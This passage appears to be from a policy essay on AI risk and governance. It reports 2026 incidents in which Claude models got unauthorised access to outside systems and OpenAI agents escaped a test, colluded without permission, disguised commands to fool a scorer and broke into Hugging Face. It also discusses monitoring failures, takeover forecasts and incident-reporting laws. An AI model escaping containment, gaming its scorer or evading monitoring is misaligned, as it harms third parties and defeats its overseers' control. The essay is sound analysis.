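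### Evidence on whether alignment carries over

Companies already use weaker models as evidence about stronger ones. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued, partly from its experience with earlier models, that its models were unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment. It also acknowledged that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

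Some experiments support the hope that alignment carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of the company's model, Claude, to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Claude's rate of misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a very different task, in which Claude itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved Claude's score on that test but not in separate audits.

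This is good evidence that training can teach a model more than the answers to a particular test. It also supports Barak's view, because the researchers found a better method by trying several and comparing the results. But the models could not have taken over in any of the situations compared, so the experiment did not show whether the same training would still work on a much more capable model with a real opportunity to do so.

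The experiments also showed that training can fail to carry over to other situations, as happened when the researchers trained models on cases like those in the test. They discovered this because they could check the models in those other situations. Researchers can repeat such checks as models improve, but they cannot safely check a model in the one situation where it could take over.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate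 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the main reason for confidence in 2026 will weaken as models become more capable. Carlsmith had expected many early safety arguments to depend on what AI systems cannot do, and warned that relying on such a claim is itself a critical try if the claim might be false.

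Barak's prediction of visible failures has done better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the tests to the real internet. Anthropic told the affected organisations and published what it found, so these were survivable failures that people could learn from.

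But the company found them slowly. It discovered three by searching about 141,000 records of Claude's work and announced them in July. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it realised that the search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, so the search relied partly on the same kind of system it was checking.

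It is also unclear whether these incidents have the same causes as a takeover would. Better isolation of test systems would prevent more accidents like these four, but might do little to stop a system with the goal of escaping. The evidence so far makes it likely that people will see many survivable failures first, but gives much less reason to believe that correcting them will prevent an unsurvivable one.

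### Less time to learn

Even if survivable failures teach the right lessons, people need time to apply them. Over eleven weeks in 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

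The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to more complicated work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the conclusion.

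A calculation shows why the pace matters. Suppose that at the old pace, 18 months would pass between a serious but survivable failure and the first system that could cause an unsurvivable one. Suppose also that people need 12 months to learn from the failure, with six spent on technical work, such as finding the cause and testing a remedy, and six on decisions and negotiations that AI does not speed up. The table assumes that AI speeds up the technical safety work as much as it speeds up progress in general.

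| Pace of AI progress | Time available | Time needed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 18 months | 12 months |
| Twice as fast | 9 months | 9 months |
| Three times as fast | 6 months | 8 months |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever some part of the learning cannot speed up. The assumption about safety work may also be optimistic. Researchers can easily measure whether a model has become better at programming, but they have no equally clear way to measure whether it has become more trustworthy. If AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, the time available will run out sooner.

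Past corrections took much longer than the table allows. The fuel tank rule after the TWA 800 crash, for example, took twelve years. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. If developers work at twice the old pace, they make about fourteen months' worth of progress in that time.

Fast progress also makes it harder to know how close the danger is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She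 added that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become able to overpower humanity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, accepts Barak's premise that progress will be fairly continuous. In the discussion of Barak's post, he wrote that he would be more hopeful if he expected AI systems to seize a company's data centre, get caught and be shut down several times before one could succeed, but he thinks progress will be too fast for that. Barak expects slower progress, with several companies releasing new models often and each model only slightly different from the last. METR's estimate somewhat supports Kokotajlo's view, though a doubling of the pace at one company falls well short of the explosive growth he fears.

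### Which AI harms allow people to learn afterwards

The two sides often have different harms in mind. Morone and Woodhouse's conditions for trial and error, bearable errors and prompt feedback, help distinguish these harms.

| Harm | Can society bear the error? | How soon would people know? | Is learning afterwards enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, bad advice and false answers | Yes, though some individuals suffer badly | Days to months | Usually |
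| An AI system breaks into computers or deletes data | Yes, while people can still stop it | Quickly, if someone keeps and checks the records | Usually |
| People gradually lose skills and control to AI | At first | Perhaps years, and the cause may be unclear | Only if they act while they can still manage without it |
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Perhaps not | Days to weeks after an attack | No, although survivors could learn |
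| One or more AI systems take over | No | Perhaps only when it is too late | No |

For the first two kinds of harm, Barak, OpenAI, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case. These failures happen often, so people have plenty of evidence to learn from, and a company can usually withdraw or retrain the system. Delaying every new model until it was proved free of such faults would give up large benefits, and Wildavsky would have objected to it for that reason.

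A gradual loss of control is harder to classify. Even if no AI system rebelled, people could hand over one decision after another until they no longer understood their institutions well enough to take the decisions back. Each step could be reversed on its own, but by then companies and governments might depend on the whole arrangement. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it resembles the arsenic that built up unnoticed in orchard soil.

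A biological attack carried out with the help of AI could be survivable and still be a terrible way to learn. Humanity would probably recover from a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, and investigators could find out how the attacker had used AI. But if a company had published the model for anyone to download, it could not recall the copies. Even someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible has strong reason to prevent such an attack.

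The same behaviour can also move from one row to another as systems improve. When Claude broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, people could switch it off, search its records and correct the tests. A much more capable system that did the same might copy itself elsewhere and erase the evidence before anyone looked. To judge whether it can safely wait for the next incident, a company therefore has to know both what type of incident occurred and what the system could have done if it had tried to avoid being stopped.

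## Whether a limited AI accident would lead to adequate action

Surviving an AI failure helps only if people then do enough about the larger danger. Many people who work on AI policy expect that response to follow a warning shot, which is a limited harm or alarming demonstration that makes a larger future danger plain to those who could act on it. If one came in time, governments that had failed to anticipate the danger could still react to it, as they did after crashes and chemical leaks. Some people say they hope for such an accident.

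### What a warning shot has to achieve

For an accident to lead to adequate action, five things have to go right:

1. It happens early enough for people to respond before an unrecoverable failure.
2. The people who could act notice it.
3. They attribute it to AI.
4. They see what it implies about the larger danger, instead of just repairing the fault that caused it.
5. A workable remedy is ready, or they can prepare one before their attention moves elsewhere.

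An alarming accident is not enough by itself, because all five steps must go right for it to lead to adequate action. To use an invented figure, suppose each step has a 70% chance of going right once the earlier ones have. The chance that all five go right is then about 17% (0.7^5). If a remedy were certain to be ready, it would be 24%. At 17%, if four such accidents happened and their results were independent, the chance that at least one led to adequate action would be about 52%. The true figure would be lower, because a government that misread the first accident for political reasons would probably misread the next one for the same reasons.

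The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy changes when officials see a problem as urgent, experts already have a workable proposal, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. These windows close quickly, so a proposal has to be ready when one opens, and it was often written years earlier for a different purpose. What a government adopts after a disaster may therefore depend as much on which proposals already existed as on what investigators found.

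An opportunity for political action can also arise without an accident. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 100 million people used it within two months, and politicians took an interest in AI. Several governments set up institutes to test AI models. But when governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain a year later, they signed only a non-binding declaration. They were paying attention to the problem by then, but nobody had a treaty ready that the main powers wanted.

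### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier and probably added to their fear. American regulators demanded better training and emergency planning. In December the companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. The companies had a strong reason to police one another, since another accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

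Other countries sent observers and improved their own training, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The accident had harmed no one abroad, and the United States could correct the faults under its own laws. The UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on its voluntary standards, and in 1982 it began sending teams to review plants when governments invited them.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to warn others if radiation from an accident may cross its borders, and the other arranges for countries to help one another. The IAEA could move quickly because the Soviet Union and its rivals were already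 members and the agency's staff knew both reactors and treaty law. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in the previous two years.

Comparing these accidents with the ozone treaty and the response to Covid-19 suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted body can bring countries together | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA |
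| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes, since the fallout led back to one reactor |
| The harm crosses borders | No | Yes |
| Governments have similar interests | Hardly, as most saw an American problem | Yes, for long enough to agree |
| A remedy is ready | Only for use within each country | Yes, the IAEA's guidelines |

This is a rough guide, because it comes from a few famous cases and the conditions overlap. But it fits the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but did less harm abroad. Governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

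Governments agreed to the Chernobyl conventions quickly, partly because the conventions required little of them. Neither convention made reactors safer, and governments did not adopt one on preventing accidents until 1994. A similar agreement on AI might require a country to warn others that a system had escaped its developers' control, which would help only if people could still stop the system.

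Three Mile Island did help in the longer run. When the world's nuclear operators founded their own association after Chernobyl, they copied its peer reviews from the institute that American operators had set up after Three Mile Island. An accident that leads only to domestic reform can therefore still produce a remedy that other countries adopt after a worse one.

### Whether rules have to wait for a crisis

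Chatham House, a British policy institute, is more hopeful about what an AI crisis could achieve. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and usually follow a failure. They see little chance of binding rules on the most advanced AI now, because the United States and China put national advantage first and most other countries worry more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. They argue that a serious crisis could make doing nothing worse for governments than cooperating.

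Their most encouraging case is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Afterwards, governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. They could do this because all the major economies were losing money at once, regulators understood how the losses spread, and most of the necessary institutions already existed. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

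Wilkinson and colleagues also describe WannaCry, malicious software that spread in May 2017. Within a day it locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Private companies and Britain's new cybersecurity centre shared information informally, and a researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. The attack was avoidable because it used a known flaw. The attack led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies, but the resulting rules were much weaker than those for banks.

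From these cases and Covid-19, they conclude that the result of a crisis depends on how leaders describe it, whether someone has accepted authority to decide, whether channels for cooperation exist, and whether the main players' interests stay aligned. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving government AI institutes a formal role in emergencies.

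The three cases are good evidence that a crisis can lead to rules, but weaker evidence that rules seldom come any other way, because all three involve crises. Governments agreed to the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 before any disaster in either place. Those agreements were easier, however, because hardly anyone was yet making money in Antarctica or in space. AI companies are already worth trillions of dollars, so the ozone treaty, which took a visible loss to achieve, is probably a better guide.

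The recommendations also require a good deal of anticipatory competence. Somebody has to decide before the crisis which dangers a draft treaty should cover and what evidence should trigger it. A government that does none of this work will have only the proposals others have prepared when the crisis comes.

Some people who fear AI argue that no accident is needed, because politicians will act once they realise that AI could kill them too, just as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. But those governments responded by racing to build the bomb. Serious talks on international control began only after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they failed. Leaders who come to believe that AI is extremely powerful may likewise decide that they need it first.

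### Which AI accidents would persuade people

In August 2026, researchers who want to immediately halt development of more capable AI examined several possible accidents that people often expect to be warning shots. They asked whether each was likely, would come in time, and would be shocking, sudden and surprising. They also asked whether people would blame AI for it and turn against further development. A response would also have to be ready, but they left this out of the comparison because it depends less on the kind of accident.

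If somebody started a pandemic with the help of AI, people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and an engineered virus need not carry any sign that AI helped to design it. An AI company might find the attacker's conversations if it had kept them, but it would also have to be willing to admit what it found. A careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts or use a model that runs on a private computer. Even if investigators established the link, governments might respond by investing in AI to develop vaccines. They might also be too busy with the pandemic to do anything about AI, while companies kept improving it.

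Military uses of AI tend to arrive gradually and to please the people who use them. About 80,000 American personnel use an AI system called Maven, which speeds up target selection. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines. A country that saw robots save its soldiers' lives would probably want more robots. Pictures of armed robots controlling a crowd in a rich democracy might cause more alarm, but people could blame the police or the robots' manufacturer.

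Cyberattacks on power, water or fuel supplies are the most likely of these accidents, since criminals and governments have carried them out for years. In 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing systems led the company to shut its pipeline, which caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine was technically more sophisticated but made little impression abroad. The public may get used to such attacks. AI companies can also argue, with some justification, that defenders need better AI to keep up.

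The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response, so governments should not wait for one. Their aim affects this conclusion. They believe that anyone who builds an AI system smarter than all humans will cause everyone's death, and they count an accident as a success only if it turns people against building more capable AI. A cyberattack that led to much more secure computers would not count, although better security would also make an AI takeover harder. Someone who wanted narrower rules would count more of the same accidents as successes. But proving that AI contributed to a pandemic is equally difficult whatever policy one prefers.

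They deferred the case of an AI system that does harm without any human attacker. The clearest example so far had occurred a month earlier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an internal test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and told the police. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from beginning to end. It suspected a leading AI company but did not know which, according to Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*,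 OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Attribution was therefore fast, but it depended on the victim noticing the attack and the developer coming forward. If the models had broken into a less watchful company, or if OpenAI had kept quiet, outsiders might have blamed criminals.

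OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and also let in independent researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Air accident investigations typically take much longer, and the researchers were there at OpenAI's invitation because no law gave them a right to enter.

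Even so, the investigators corrected the first account of the incident. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to steal the answers to their test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the models could already work out the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the automatic scoring system so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents (separately running copies that OpenAI meant to keep apart) had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

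The agents' attempts to falsify records also surprised Cotra. In about 7% of the records the investigators studied, an agent had disguised a command it ran. These looked like small experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators did not see any agent succeed in changing a record afterwards. But their evidence ended on 13 July, several days before the activity stopped, so they could not rule out such changes, a problem that air accident investigators rarely face with flight recorders.

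### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It identified four kinds of misbehaviour that contributed to it: cheating to get a higher score, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

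Training had probably made the cheating worse. OpenAI found that models had sometimes scored highly during training after getting round the intended rules, which taught them to do it again. Some agents, however, recognised that the others were attacking a real company and refused to join in.

OpenAI had also left out many of the protections it uses for released products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In a later test, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system, which checks the reasoning models write down as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

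OpenAI staff had already seen several warning signs. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one team noticed that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff on duty decided not to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed. The managers who handled the crash did not know what the other team had seen in May.

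NASA had treated foam strikes similarly, repairing the damage and continuing to fly. OpenAI's staff had six weeks of warnings instead of twenty years, and their models were improving during that time. OpenAI accepted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

### What changed by December

The incident did not cause all of the AI policy developments in the following months. The table gives the reasons that the people involved, or reporters, offered for the main ones.

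| Measure | Reason given |
|---|---|
| OpenAI strengthens its controls on training and internal tests | The incident and, separately, the abilities of its next model, Astra |
| Anthropic searches the records of its own tests | The incident |
| Alabama's attorney general demands documents from OpenAI | The incident |
| Senator Josh Hawley plans an investigation of OpenAI | The incident and others like it |
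| Two members of Congress propose the AI Kill Switch Act | The danger of AI systems "going rogue", a day after OpenAI's announcement |
| Three senators negotiate a safety bill | Mainly a researcher's resignation from Anthropic |
| California passes two laws on outside assessment of AI | No link to the incident reported |
| Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | A run of safety failures, according to one reporter |

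OpenAI made the most specific changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the pause and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for ways to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. The company shut away the model mainly responsible for the attack, isolated its tests more strictly, and extended its monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models. When a severe alarm goes off, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, or they must pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop and ask for help when a task is impossible.

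These measures address most of the causes in the report, and the rule about alarms addresses the mistake of 27 June. But they are one company's rules for itself, and it can relax them when they become inconvenient. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run and delaying Astra, but it has since released Astra models to the public.

The incident also revealed problems elsewhere. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), Anthropic responded with a search that uncovered break-ins by its own models. Meta made a similar disclosure in August, and LawAI (2026) includes Britain's AI Security Institute among the organisations that announced serious failures to contain their test systems. Without the first disclosure, these organisations might not have looked for such problems or made them public.

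Officials did less. The inquiries in Alabama and the Senate concern the incident directly, but they only gather facts. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office what had happened. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) finds that European law required a report in this case but might not require one for future incidents.

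The other political measures are harder to attribute. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared so soon after OpenAI's announcement that its sponsors had probably written most of it beforehand, as Kingdon would expect in a policy window. The senators' bill was prompted more by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. LaCasse cites unnamed people close to the talks for this, so the account may be incomplete. Still, it suggests that one person's public warning can move politicians as much as a real accident.

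California's laws provide for independent assessors of new models by 2028 and a register of AI auditors by 2029. The White House accord asks companies to police themselves, though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the accord leaves room for future laws. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills.

So far the break-in has led to real corrections inside AI companies but no new binding limits on them. It is too early to call the response a failure, because less than five months have passed, about as long as governments took to adopt the Chernobyl conventions. But AI is improving fast enough to make a long delay dangerous.

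### Disagreement over the lesson

The incident was sudden, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, so it passed several tests that a pandemic would fail. It did much less well on the fourth step, because people disagreed about what it showed. Some security experts saw ordinary carelessness, while Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against the most dangerous forms of AI, saw a reason to ban superintelligence worldwide. *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (Bolt, 2026) reports that even the victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought existing cybercrime laws were probably enough.

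*Cybersecurity Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands*, from CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, draws nearly the opposite lesson to Miotti's. Hugging Face asked a leading commercial model to help with its defence, but the model's safety rules interfered, and the company had to use a Chinese model that anyone can download. CEPA therefore warns against rushing into new laws that could keep useful models from defenders. The episode shows that badly designed safeguards can do harm, but not that OpenAI's models should have been able to reach Hugging Face in the first place.

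Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI encouraged the wrong lesson when its apology advertised its models as so capable and determined that they fought their way out. She does not think the company staged the incident, but she worries that people who accept its description will look for ways to stop an overpowering machine, such as a kill switch, and neglect the company's failures. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, built an inadequate test environment and put another company at risk, and no outside body was overseeing it.

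She would instead require companies to report incidents, let independent auditors examine how they contain and test their models, pay for harm to others, and meet security standards in their laboratories. She also points out that a poor rule can be very hard to remove once companies have organised themselves around it, as with cookie notices on websites.

The August report supports much of her argument, though she wrote before it came out. OpenAI could already have stopped the test on 27 June, but its staff decided not to. A better switch would not have helped, because they did not realise they needed to use it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stressing that the models caused damage during development, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late.

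But Klonick goes too far when she says the models escaped because someone left the door open. The models found unknown flaws, and hundreds of agents cooperated in ways their developers had not planned. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour involved. A company can be careless with a system that is dangerous in itself, and rules for the laboratory would address only part of that problem. The bill she criticises is also less misguided than she suggests, because it would require companies to report safety incidents, as she herself proposes.

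People can support her remedies even if they disagree about how dangerous AI will become. The remedies would probably have prevented or shortened this incident. Whether they would be enough against a more capable system depends on whether auditors and monitors could still see what it was doing.

Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months of the August report, and that such an operation could eventually grow into a takeover. Her personal forecast assumes that capabilities will keep improving very fast. The agents in July were mostly trying to deceive a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. If later agents do try to hide from people, investigators may find much less evidence after the next serious incident, and she is not sure that anyone will get such a clear warning again.

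## What AI institutions have built so far

OpenAI told the public about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although no American law required it to, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). California already had a law on reporting AI incidents and New York had passed one, but legislators had designed both for much worse events. Companies and governments have also set up arrangements to prevent harm, though most of these still rely on companies' promises.

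| Arrangement | Competence | What triggers it | Who acts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York reporting laws | Reactive | Mostly death, injury or very large damage | The company reports to a state office | Most near misses, and independent investigators |
| European incident reporting | Reactive | Serious harm or a serious security breach | The company reports to the EU's AI Office | Near misses that never lead to harm |
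| If-then commitments | Anticipatory | A model reaches a stated level of ability or risk | The company | A barrier to rewriting the promise |
| Tests, safety cases and risk models | Anticipatory | Usually a planned release | The company, sometimes with outside testers | An agreed limit on acceptable risk |
| White House accord | Anticipatory | Fixed dates | Six companies and the auditors they hire | Legal force |
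| Three bills in Congress | Mainly anticipatory | Evidence of danger, or a planned release | A new federal regulator | Congress has not passed them |

### What companies have to report

California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

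1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

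A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have evaded the control of its developer or user, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

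The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same four kinds of event but gives developers only 72 hours to report one, starting when they have good reason to believe it has occurred. The final text allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

An earlier version of the bill also covered events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said that version would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

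Booth describes the two laws as covering only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but they also cover deception of the developer, even if nobody is hurt. Investigators later found that some of OpenAI's agents had disguised their commands, so a lawyer could argue that the break-in counted as deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI could have replied that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It is therefore open to dispute whether the laws require a company to report the clearest loss of control so far.

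European law sets a lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Under the definition in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a single death can qualify, as can serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws protecting fundamental rights.

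Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must later send an analysis of the root cause.

A separate reporting rule, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the main requirements for many of these systems will not apply until December 2027, so the rule will probably have little effect on them before then.

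### The near misses that fall below the thresholds

The table applies these rules to some invented events.

| Event | Reportable in California and New York? | Reportable under the European Code? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within five days |
| A model breaks into a company's computers and causes $10 million of damage | No | Yes, within five days |
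| A model gives someone expert help with a biological weapon, but police arrest them before they build it | No | Probably not |
| A model escapes from a test, and staff switch it off before it reaches anyone else's computers | No, unless it also deceived its developer | Probably not |
| A model in ordinary use deceives staff to avoid monitoring, and they catch it in time | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not |

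The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers have to mention near misses only as background in a report on a serious incident. A company with several near misses but no serious incident may therefore have nothing to report. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, also collect reports of minor failures.

A wider reporting duty would produce many reports. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of isolated test environments before and that the company tries to patch each weakness. Investigators could use that many reports to look for patterns across companies, but each report would need to be short so that staff don't spend their time on paperwork.

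The laws may also miss some capable models. Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* (2026) that developers can improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. An ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might then take only 10^24, a hundredth of California's threshold.

Finally, learning from an incident takes more than a report. Neither state has created an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, whose experts examine the evidence themselves. Both states keep the reports out of public records, and New York will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2028. Developers could therefore repeat a competitor's dangerous mistake before they learn of it.

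### Borrowing from aviation

Companies also have good reason to stay silent if a report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. *How to Deal with an AI Near-Miss* (Kris Shrishak, 2023) proposed a confidential reporting system for AI, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, 2024) drew on several industries and recommended combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

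Europe has taken a small step in this direction. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that this principle has not yet been shown to hold in practice. The principle also offers much weaker protection than US law gives to pilots' reports and aviation accident investigations.

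Such protection need not let a careless AI company avoid paying for the harm it causes, though critics could raise that objection. Aviation's rules protect people who report honest mistakes, but airlines can still be sued. Similar rules for AI could protect an engineer who reports that a test environment leaks, while leaving the company liable if it ignores the report and a model then breaks into a hospital's network.

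Governments also need to decide which incidents to tell one another about. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents, most of them real. The first step is to determine whether AI was a cause. If it was, help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control leads straight to an international response, even if nobody has been harmed. They borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

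Under the criteria, officials would judge other incidents by how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can reverse it. They would also group incidents with the same cause. Gomez and colleagues cite one AI system that generated sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A regulator that judged each image separately could miss the scale of the harm.

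Under the method, five of the ten incidents warranted an international response, two a lesser alert and three no international action. The method discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which its developers had listed as a near miss, so even criteria written with near misses in mind can exclude one. The test also covered only ten cases, all judged by the people who wrote the criteria, which is too little evidence to show how well officials would apply the criteria in a crisis.

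### If-then commitments

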